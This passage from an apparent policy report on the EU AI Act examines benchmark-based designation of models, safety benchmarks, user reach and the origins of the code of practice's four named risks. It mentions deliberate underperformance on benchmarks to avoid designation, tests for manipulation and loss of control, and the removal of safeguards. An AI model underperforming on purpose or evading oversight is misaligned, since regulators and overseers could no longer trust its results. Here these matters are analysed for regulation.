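| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

The products add up to 6.23. Subtracting 5.25, a constant that accounts for the column averages, leaves 0.98. With unrounded weights the score is 0.99.

The formula does not say how high a score has to be. For that, the regulator picks a reference model that it considers just advanced enough, and that model's score becomes the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an arbitrary example. The results for four of their models, next to the estimates of training compute from earlier in this report, show how far the method can depart from the 10^25 presumption:

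| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

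DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 72B are below the compute threshold but reach the capability cut-off. Models like these are the best argument for a second test alongside compute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the threshold compute but misses the cut-off, scoring well below GPT-4o.

The choice of reference model matters more than the statistics. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. With OpenAI's o1-preview, only o1-preview and o3-mini do. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that by July 2025 a realistic reference would be o1 or Claude Sonnet 4. They left the choice to the enforcement authority as a matter of law, policy and risk. That is reasonable, but it means their method ranks models without determining which ones qualify under the Act.

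The ranking as a whole was fairly stable, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Removing any one benchmark gave values of 0.91 to 0.93, and adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave 0.97. But a regulator cares most about the models near the cut-off. By the formula, errors of that size move a score by about 0.13. Mistral Large was only 0.05 below GPT-4o, and Qwen-2.5 72B was 0.12 above it, so chance could have put either on the other side of GPT-4o.

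The data were also poor, as Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledged. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer says matched o1, ranked 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a score of 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly higher than o1-preview's. That figure is very unlikely to be right, and it may be one of the few missing entries that they filled in by statistical estimation. Such errors can affect other models' scores too, because all 33 rows determine the weights. The exercise shows that the procedure is workable, but these numbers are too unreliable for classifying models.

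The weights were almost equal, between 23% and 26% for each benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggested using a plain weighted average on a scale from 0 to 1, which would lose little and be easier to explain. On that scale GPT-4o scores 0.638 and Mistral Large 0.635. A single average also hides real differences, because the first principal component accounted for only 69% of the variation among the models.

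For actual use, they recommended adding two agent tests, one on software repair and one on machine-learning engineering. To save money, a provider would run the cheap tests first and stop if the model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro. Otherwise it would run GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, and stop if the model scored below 40% on the first and 45% on the second. They also proposed that the authority review the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months and drop any benchmark on which the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

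A provider that wants to avoid designation has a reason to do badly on benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues relied partly on reputation to counter this, because companies advertise their scores to customers. They also wanted fixed test procedures, a ban on training on the test questions, and a rule that the regulator's result prevails if the regulator gets a higher score by the same method. These safeguards are decent for question-and-answer tests but weaker for agent tests, where results depend heavily on the tools and instructions the tester supplies.

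### Rating the difficulty of each question

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, rejected averaging scores across benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a model can guess correctly. They were addressing the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose at all, but their objection applies equally to the scores used for designation.

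In the method Burden and colleagues proposed, a language model follows a written guide to rate how much each question demands of several abilities. They selected four broad ones: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. To measure a model's reasoning, for example, the tester takes the questions at each level of reasoning demand, leaves out those that demand more of some other ability, and finds the level at which the model being tested succeeds half the time. They recommended a set of more than 16,000 questions that other researchers had already rated this way.

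The scale's main advantage is that it still works when a benchmark becomes too easy, because testers can add harder questions, rate them by the same guide, and compare new models with old ones. Ideally the levels would also correspond to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. But checking level 5 directly would take around 100,000 test subjects, so the top of the scale, where the most advanced models are, would have to be extrapolated.

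Burden and colleagues' cut-off of 4 is too high for deciding which models are general-purpose. They thought it would match most people's idea of such a model and named GPT-4o as an example, but in their table GPT-4o averages only 3.90 and Llama 3.1 405B 3.73. A model with only 14 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, passes with 4.13. The scale looks more useful for identifying the most advanced models, since o1 scores 5.33, far above GPT-4o.

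### A second trigger for harmful behaviour

Hobbhahn and colleagues measured capability but expressly did not address whether it is the right basis for systemic-risk status. Vanschoren argued in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025) that a very capable model need not be very dangerous, and that a model behind the state of the art may still help with a cyberattack. He proposed a dual trigger, in which the regulator considers both a model's general capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks, which test whether it produces dangerous or harmful output.

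Testing would have two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control, such as chats with simulated users. Models above a certain capability level, and any intended for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to expensive tests for particular risks. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the level.

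The tiers undercut part of the reason for having two triggers. The first tier, which takes few resources, doesn't check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. A mediocre model with a dangerous capability in one of those fields would normally leave the process before anyone tested for it. Vanschoren used this same case to show that capability scores are not enough. Adding a short test for each of the four named risks to the first tier would fix most of this problem, but would take more resources.

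AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that Vanschoren discusses, measures how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal content in 12 categories. He noted that many models fail more than 10% of the time. But refusal rates reflect a model's safeguards more than how much harm it could do. A weak model with no safety training might comply with every request for help with a weapon but give useless answers, while a strong model with good safeguards might refuse them all until someone removes the safeguards. A regulator would therefore have to read refusal rates together with tests of dangerous knowledge and skill.

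Vanschoren called safety benchmarking "quite mature" for cybersecurity but said tests for manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. For manipulation, he cited an OpenAI test in which one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. For loss of control, he cited measurements of how long a task a model can complete on its own. He also thought fixed tests would miss weaknesses that human experts find by actively attacking a model. He mostly recommended building better tests, with public funding and common standards. A designation in 2025 could hardly have relied on the existing benchmarks alone.

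### What existing benchmarks can support

Recital 111 holds benchmarks to the same standard as compute thresholds. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre itself have given reasons to doubt that most benchmarks meet it. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise the way people test AI. The review came out in February 2025, before the code's third draft, but nothing on record shows that the drafters used it. Eriksson later helped edit the studies by Hobbhahn's group and by Vanschoren, which both refer to the review.

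The review groups the criticisms into nine problems, and the Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises some of them. Many benchmarks do not measure what their makers claim, and some lack a clear definition of what they are supposed to measure. Companies use scores to impress customers, which discourages them from examining the tests closely. Models also improve so fast that they reach near-perfect scores before regulators start using a benchmark.

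The capability proposal handles the last of these problems well, because of its six-monthly updates, but the others less well. It suggests that one sign of a good benchmark is that companies use it in their own comparisons or that more than 100 papers cite it, which would favour the tests with commercial roots. It also requires the questions to be public so that providers can test themselves, but public questions can end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested that the authority could keep some questions hidden as a check, which seems necessary.

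*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how much popular benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's code. The researchers combined five benchmarks that large developers commonly report with Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort every question by the capabilities and behavioural tendencies that the code lists, after checking it against 597 questions that human experts had sorted. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

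The code does not link its list of capabilities and tendencies to the four named risks, so the researchers drew up the links themselves. The last column below shows only the questions on the ability most central to each risk:

| Named risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 (persuading or deceiving) |
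| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 (knowledge of such threats) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 (offensive cyber skills) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 (autonomy) |

The 88.2% figure for manipulation is misleading because almost all of those questions concern false statements and social bias. Any factual exam question could count as a test for false statements, since a model may answer it wrongly. Only 0.3% of the questions deal with persuasion or deception. Most of the 844 questions for loss of control are similarly weak evidence, because they test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Prandi and colleagues found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

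The low shares for weapons and cyber offence are partly a result of selection, because the researchers left out coding tests and specialised ones such as SecureBio, a biology test that both OpenAI and Anthropic report. MMLU supplies 115,700 of the questions, although its test has only about 14,000, so the collection apparently includes practice material. Some of the sorting also looks doubtful. Gemini classed 1,852 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests academic knowledge, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and these make up more than half of the count for weapons.

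Correcting the doubtful entries would lower the general benchmarks' coverage further. Prandi and colleagues concluded that public benchmarks cannot by themselves show that a provider has assessed systemic risk as the code requires. This finding is equally relevant to designation, because tests such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA-diamond can help to show that a model is among the most capable but reveal almost nothing about the four named risks. The Commission would need specialised evaluations for those.

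### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines harms that depend on how many people use a model. A chat assistant affects which facts its users see and how topics are framed. The effect on one person may be tiny, but a consistent slant repeated across millions of conversations could shift public opinion. The paper's examples include models that reinforce gender stereotypes in stories, spread American cultural norms, give wrong information about climate change, or tend to argue against AI regulation.

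A model does not have to be advanced to do any of this. Röttger and colleagues thought such harms were less severe than those they expected from the most capable models, and that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they considered these harms, which come from ordinary use and need no malicious user, almost certain to be happening already. They cited no measurement of how much a widely used model changes its users' views, so their confidence rests on reasoning.

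They defined reach as the number of people who interact directly with a given model. Someone who types into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an AI-written article or gets a decision from an automated system does not. Including indirect exposure, they argued, would bring in practically every internet user. Companies would report three figures each month for every model they offer:

- registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests through an app or website;
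- for services without registration, the number of internet addresses that did so;
- customers who did so through a programming interface, the connection that other software uses to call the model.

The last figure can be far too low, because one such customer may be a company with a million users of its own. Röttger and colleagues solved this by requiring whoever runs the customer-facing service to report as well, and considered the resulting double counting negligible. They ruled out downloads, search volumes and similar public figures because these do not show how many people use a model. Surveys would not work either, since most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

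Röttger and colleagues expected that a company would have to report once it had thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and that reach would become relevant to systemic risk at perhaps millions of users per model. These are guesses, because nobody outside the companies has the figures. The researchers therefore suggested collecting reports for several months before fixing the thresholds. Their plan would also require reports from firms that only host other companies' models, but they did not examine whether the Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

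The definition is easy to measure but misses some of the most worrying cases. A model that runs inside a power grid may have very few direct users, and the study explicitly leaves out such critical uses. Stanford's 2023 proposal to measure market impact would have come closer to covering them, because it counted the applications that depend on a model.

Designating a model for its reach would also trigger duties that fit it poorly. Röttger and colleagues pointed out that the code's drafters chose the four named risks in the third draft because all of them concern the most advanced capabilities. The draft listed discrimination and harm to democratic processes only as further risks to consider. The general duties to assess and reduce risks could still apply to a biased model with many users, but tests for weapons knowledge and protection against theft would do little about its bias.

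### How the Commission has used the power

There is no confirmed case of the Commission designating a model. One unofficial website reports three designations in May 2026, but no other source has confirmed them. The list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish would show whether the report is correct. Until a designation is confirmed, it is unclear how the Commission weighs the seven criteria or how much the presumption about 10,000 business users matters in practice. DeepSeek's models, which are strong but below the compute threshold, would have been natural early candidates.

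The AI Office has been more visibly active in gathering information. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer, wrote that they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests, and that they gave an insight into what the Office expects. Such requests do not classify a model, but they could help with later designations because companies hold most of the facts listed in Annex XIII, including parameter counts, training data and user numbers.

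Access to documents may not be enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argued that providers make judgements the Office cannot easily see, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they are not obliged to disclose these as decisions. She proposed a public classification that would make such choices visible without prescribing them. DeepSeek-R1's 31st place in the JRC example supports her point, since a token limit alone made one of the strongest models of early 2025 look like one of the weakest.

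The Office may also want to see more of the testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

The 36 people in the Office's evaluation unit would have time to run the capability tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted each benchmark to take one skilled person no more than about three days to set up and run, so all six would take at most about 18 working days for a first model and less for later ones. To show that a model is dangerous as well as capable, the Commission would also need expert attacks on its safeguards and experiments on whether it helps people to do harm, which take far more time.

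## Expert reviews and company documents behind the code's list of risks

Under the code of practice, the provider of a model with systemic risk must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The experts who drafted the code reached these four by shortening, over eight months, a longer list in the Act's recitals, which goes back to a G7 text and to promises by AI companies. They did not rank harms by the strength of the evidence. They cited little research, but they explained many of their changes, and some passages follow older documents so closely that the source is clear.

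### From Recital 110 to four risks

Recital 110 gives two sets of examples of systemic risk. The first covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious harm to public health and safety, damage to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The second covers risks that "international approaches" had identified so far: loss of control, CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or sector.

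The second set follows the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 governments published for AI developers on 30 October 2023, less than six weeks before the political agreement on the Act. Much of the G7 wording repeats the voluntary commitments that seven American AI companies made at the White House that July. All three texts refer to lower "barriers to entry" for making weapons and to help with the "operational use" of cyberattacks, and both phrases are still in the final code. The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later ones were partly copied from the earlier ones.

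The first draft, of November 2024, made six risks compulsory. Digi-Con's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* describes the draft's taxonomy as sorting systemic risks by type, nature and source. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, of December 2024, was the first to explain how the chairs had chosen the risks. Some considerations came from the legal definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it could spread faster than defences, set off other harms, prove irreversible or be caused by a few people. The rest were practical considerations, namely that a risk should be recognised in major international documents, that providers should be able to assess it, and that existing work should have shown that at least some aspects of it can be assessed.

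The chairs took discrimination off the compulsory list in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), and the final text kept the four risks that remained on it. The third draft also deleted the practical considerations, which the chairs said might change and might depend on the signatory's circumstances.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Risks left to the provider's judgement | Reason given |
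|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 110 of the Act | None (examples only) | All of the examples | What international approaches had identified, for the second set |
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Others, such as major accidents and loss of privacy | Selection criteria followed only in the second draft |
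| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight (now including automated AI research) | Infrastructure failures; privacy and surveillance; illegal content; other large-scale harms | Legal definition, nature of the harm, practical considerations |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Public health, safety and security; fundamental rights, now including non-discrimination; society as a whole | Focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities; other laws deal better with the rest |
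| Final code, July 2025 | CBRN; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Same broad types, but the provider must draw on the listed examples when it looks for further risks | Types, nature and sources of risk; international approaches |

At first it was not settled whether the list belonged in the code. In a box in the second draft, the AI Office suggested that the list might eventually fit better in its own guidelines, because systemic risk is a basic concept of the Act and has to mean the same thing for providers that do not sign the code.

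The definitions changed along with the headings. The second draft defined manipulation as large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, and gave election interference as an example. The third draft described it as distorting people's behaviour so that they make decisions they otherwise would not have made, and mentioned neither elections nor democracy. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues extended the definition to beliefs as well as behaviour and added that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

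The definition of loss of control also became broader. The second and third drafts tied it to threats to safety or to other systemic risks. The final definition covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, without requiring a particular scale of harm. For CBRN harm, the second draft covered only attacks with weapons, and the third added accidents.

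### What the drafters cited

In the part of the second draft on systemic risk, the chairs cited no academic papers. They did name reports, declarations and technical standards, and most of these references disappeared before the final version:

| Document | Use in the second draft | Place in the final safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct (G7) | Example of a document that recognises a risk | Not named |
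| Interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI | Same | Not named |
| Interim report of the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI | Same | Not named |
| OECD report on potential future AI risks and benefits | Same | Not named |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Precedent for disclosing whether outsiders influence release decisions | Not named, though the duty remains |
| Three Lines model (Institute of Internal Auditors) | Model for dividing responsibility for risk within a company | Not named, though a similar division remains |
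| RAND's security levels | Required level of protection against theft | RAND report named once, as an example of guidance |
| Cybersecurity standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST 800-53 | Benchmarks for security measures | Not named |

The first four documents served only as examples for one consideration, which the chairs called "coverage". Coverage shows that a risk is widely recognised, but not how likely or severe it is. A risk could meet this consideration because governments had repeated one another's concerns, and the history of Recital 110 suggests this happened to some extent.

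*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, is the only research report named in the code's final safety chapter. It grades protection against the theft of a model's parameters on five levels. In the second and third drafts, the chairs asked companies to reach level 3, which should stop capable criminal groups and insiders. In the final text, each company sets its own security goal and describes how far its measures match guidance such as RAND's.

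RAND had more influence on the final text than this single mention suggests. Samwald and colleagues define the outside attackers that a company must consider as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the target. RAND describes the attackers at its third level in almost the same words, with the budget in dollars. Samwald and colleagues give no reference for their definition. The citations therefore show only the minimum that the drafters used, and other passages may have uncredited sources that are harder to recognise.

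Most of the reasons the chairs did give refer to feedback. Their notes on the commitments in the second draft, which explain changes from the first, often mention respondents, providers and other stakeholders but cite no study. In the opening statement of the third draft, the chairs counted more than 1,100 submissions over three rounds, including 336 on the second draft. They did not report how many respondents wanted each risk on the list or what evidence those respondents offered.

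This feedback led directly to one change in the list. The chairs had renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight" in the second draft, but they restored the old name in the third because stakeholders found it clearer. Elected politicians also took part in the discussions. According to the European Commission's timeline, the European Parliament invited the chairs and vice-chairs on 11 December 2024, eight days before the second draft came out.

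### The International AI Safety Report

The most thorough scientific review among the documents the drafters named was the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, later renamed the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, with contributions from about 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The report summarised published research on what general-purpose AI could do, what might go wrong and how to reduce the risks, but did not recommend specific policies.

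The interim and full versions of the report were both available before the third draft. The second draft cited the interim version as an example of international recognition. The third took its definitions of "open-weight" and "fully open" models from the full version, but these definitions are unrelated to the choice of risks. The final chapter does not mention the report.

There is some sign of influence in the first draft, which described CBRN harm as "dual-use science risks", the heading that the interim report had used for its section on biological and chemical dangers. The drafters could not simply have taken over the report's categories, however, because its writers used the word "systemic" differently:

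| Category in the full edition | Risks it covers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable products; bias; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Disruption of labour markets; unequal access to AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environmental damage; loss of privacy; copyright infringement |

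None of the code's four risks is in the international report's systemic category, which covers harms from the widespread use of AI across society. The code's drafters had to use the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues later criticised that definition, and the international report shows that experts were already using a different one.

The report's findings support listing the four risks as serious concerns, but they do not explain why those four made the final list and discrimination did not. The report treats it as well established that AI systems reproduce social biases, sometimes with concrete harm to people. On loss of control, it describes broad agreement that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities and wide disagreement about how likely it would become. If the drafters had chosen risks by the strength of evidence of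 present harm, they would have kept discrimination before loss of control.

### People who supplied evidence and also drafted

Yoshua Bengio chaired both the International AI Safety Report and Working Group 3. Daniel Privitera, his vice-chair in the working group, was a lead writer of the report. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was in the report's writing group and was a vice-chair of Working Group 1, which handled transparency and copyright. The UK's AI Safety Institute, which Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl had helped to set up, provided the report's secretariat.

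When the chairs cited the interim report as evidence that a risk was recognised, they were partly relying on the work of their own members. The report had many other contributors, and its advisory panel represented governments with very different interests. Working Group 2, under Matthias Samwald, was mainly responsible for preparing the risk list, although all the chairs and vice-chairs signed the drafts.

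Something similar is true of the company frameworks and the compute threshold. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of Working Group 4, had co-written the 2023 proposal to regulate the most advanced models and the 2024 paper on risk thresholds. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs partly for their independence, which the drafts describe as including having no financial interests. This excludes financial conflicts, but a researcher may still be attached to ideas he has already defended in print.

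The overlap means that the report and the code are not independent judgements of how important these risks are. It is not surprising, since few people knew the subject well in 2024, and a group that excluded everyone who had written about it would have been less competent.

### How providers are meant to find further risks

The four named risks are a minimum. Under Measure 2.1 of the final code, Samwald and colleagues require each signatory to look for others as well, in three stages:

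1. The provider compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that might be systemic. It works from five types, according to whether the harm would affect fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety or society as a whole. It must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes, economic insecurity, environmental harm and the concentration of power.
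2. It analyses the nature of each risk and its possible sources, such as the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the way it is released.
3. It decides which of these risks are systemic and come from its model.

In the first stage, the provider must consider general research and data, what it knows about its own and similar models (including past incidents), and relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel or other bodies the Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the network of national AI safety institutes.

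In the third stage, the provider checks each risk against the Act's definition of systemic risk. Six further characteristics contribute to this assessment, including whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or with its reach. The third draft did not list reach.

Suppose a model gives worse advice to job applicants with foreign names. Discrimination is among the examples, so the provider has to consider it. The effect could be large if thousands of firms use the model, and it could spread through their products. But much older models have similar biases, so the provider could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and remove it from the list. It would be harder to dismiss the risk of a model identifying anonymous people from scattered clues, if weaker models could not do it. Providers must consider other risks but have much freedom in what they conclude.

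The report that a signatory sends to the AI Office before releasing a model must describe how the signatory considered the five types of risk and justify its conclusions. Measurable risk tiers are compulsory for the four named risks. If an additional risk counts as systemic, the signatory must also set criteria for deciding whether it is acceptable, but these do not have to include measurable tiers where tiers do not suit the risk.

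Signatories to the code must gather information that does not depend on a particular model. Literature reviews are only one of the suggested methods, which also include web searches, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and consultations with affected groups. The depth of a review should fit the risk. The second draft included a suggested target of two kinds of model-independent evidence, on average, for the highest risk tier. The chairs dropped it in the third draft because companies could game the number.

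They also changed their minds about who decides what good science is:

| Version | Meaning of "state of the art" | Standard for model evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | For evaluations, methods that most AI safety researchers would count among the best | Key results on the most severe risks reviewed about as thoroughly as a paper submitted to a major conference |
| Third draft | The most up-to-date methods according to industry consensus or AI Office guidance | Reported results as rigorous as an accepted paper at a major conference or in a leading journal |
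| Final code | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what providers accept as best practice | Valid inside and outside the test setting, and reproducible; peer review is one way to show reproducibility |

The final definition of the state of the art is the most demanding of the three on paper, because a company cannot meet it merely by matching its competitors. It is also harder to enforce than the earlier two, since somebody has to decide where the forefront is. Qualified evaluators are supposed to help with this. They need a doctorate or recognised publications relevant to the risk, experience of designing a published test, or three years of relevant work.

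### Company frameworks as precedent

The drafters could also draw on safety policies that leading developers had already adopted. These policies set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published the first well-known example in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish such policies.

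The first commitment of the final code requires every signatory to have a framework that follows the same logic, describing levels of capability in advance and linking safeguards to each. In the second draft, the chairs called this an "if-then" requirement. They also told signatories to consider other companies' public frameworks when updating their own, and proposed, as an indicator of success, that a framework should match those of comparable providers in rigour, breadth and depth.

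The frameworks in force when the third draft appeared in March 2025 covered the four risks unevenly:

| Developer and date of framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Model autonomy | Persuasion |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Yes | Under investigation, no threshold | Automated AI research | No |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research; deceptive behaviour | No |
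| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological only | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Advanced autonomy | No |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research | No |

Company precedent was strong for CBRN weapons and cyber offence, and fairly strong for loss of control, although companies mostly tracked particular abilities that might lead to it. There was almost no precedent for manipulation. Anthropic had considered persuasion and thought it too poorly understood to include. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025, while the drafters were working on the final text. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September, two months after the code came out. Manipulation is on the code's list mainly because lawmakers had mentioned disinformation and threats to democratic values in Recital 110, and the drafters kept it despite contrary company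 practice.

None of these frameworks set a threshold for discrimination. Developers did publish bias test results in their model documentation, so the lack of a threshold does not mean they could not measure discrimination.

Lily Stelling, Ze Shen Chin and their co-authors made the most systematic comparison of the draft code with company practice in April 2025, in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*. For each measure under the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments, they searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for passages that resembled what the code would require. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For a majority of the measures, documents from at least five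 companies contained relevant passages.

The survey is good evidence that large developers were familiar with most of the draft. This makes it harder for them to argue that people who did not understand the industry invented the measures. The survey was published three months before the final code, so the drafters could have used it, but they did not cite it.

A quotation from a company's policy does not show that the measure works. The survey recorded what companies had written and was explicitly not an assessment of legal compliance. A relevant passage may cover only part of a measure, and a company may carry out its promise badly or not at all. A practice that suits a firm with thousands of employees may be too expensive for a smaller one. Most importantly, several companies can adopt the same safeguard without anyone having tested whether it reduces harm.

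The code also did not require every measure that companies had already adopted. In the third draft, the chairs acknowledged that publishing frameworks and model reports was already common in the industry. But to stay closer to the Act, they limited the duty to publish to cases where publication was necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The final text requires only summaries, under the same condition, which is less than some companies were already publishing.

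### The dispute over fundamental rights

Taking discrimination off the compulsory list caused the sharpest political argument about the risks. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They objected that the third draft made it voluntary to assess and mitigate risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and argued that a code should not narrow a law the Parliament and the member states had agreed. Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, made similar objections, arguing that discrimination and loss of privacy were already affecting people while some of the compulsory risks were still largely hypothetical.

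The chairs had anticipated the objection in the notes to the third draft. They wrote that some of the risks they had removed were serious but "better addressed" through the Act's own chapters on AI systems or through other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities but left room for providers to add others, to avoid fixing too narrow a set while so much was uncertain.

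The critics focused on which harms were best documented, while the chairs focused on which harms depended on having a very advanced model. The Act gives some support to both, because its definition of systemic risk explicitly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights but covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues thought the law supports a reading in which the most advanced models must markedly raise a risk for it to count as systemic. On that reading, the chairs had a reasonable legal case for leaving discrimination out, since bias does not obviously grow as models improve.

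Removing discrimination conflicts with the chairs' earlier reasoning, though. In the second draft, they had treated large-scale illegal discrimination as meeting the same definition, with the good argument that developers might build many products on one model and pass its discriminatory patterns on to all of them. The practical considerations also favoured including discrimination, since international documents recognised it and researchers already had ways to measure it. The chairs deleted those considerations and discrimination in the same draft, without explaining why their view of the definition had changed.

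The argument about other laws is only partly convincing. The GDPR protects personal data, and the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, but neither generally requires developers to test a model for bias before release. The AI Act's chapters on AI systems come closest, because they place duties on high-risk uses such as selecting job applicants. Those duties fall mainly on the firms that make or use the finished product, and these firms may be unable to correct a bias in the underlying model. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed these duties, so the protection the chairs were counting on will arrive later than they could have expected.

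The final code partly addressed the critics' objections. Samwald and colleagues restored democracy and fundamental rights to the definition of manipulation. They also required companies to include the wider examples in their search for risks, where the third draft had offered them for "potential consideration". They added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of risk. Companies must also report serious incidents in which their model led to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, within 15 days of learning that the model was involved. The second draft had left such breaches out of the incidents that companies should focus on finding.

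Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list. A provider can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk from discrimination, but it must give the AI Office its reasons.

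## Experiments and incidents behind the four named risks

The documents the chairs named show that governments and companies took the four risks seriously. Experiments are needed to test whether models could cause such harm, and the chairs cited none in the code. Several were public by 10 July 2025, though, and the drafters probably knew the main ones, since Bengio and Privitera had worked on an expert review of this literature. Most of the better experiments came later, and real incidents also occurred in 2026.

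### How far to trust a test

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, pointed out that nobody had set standards for evaluating general-purpose models, although the AI Act had just made such evaluations compulsory for the most advanced ones. The four researchers, from RAND and the think tank Interface, proposed four qualities that an evaluation should have:

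- Internal validity: the result reflects what happened in the test and does not come from a flaw in the method. Rewording a benchmark's questions, for example, can change the scores substantially.
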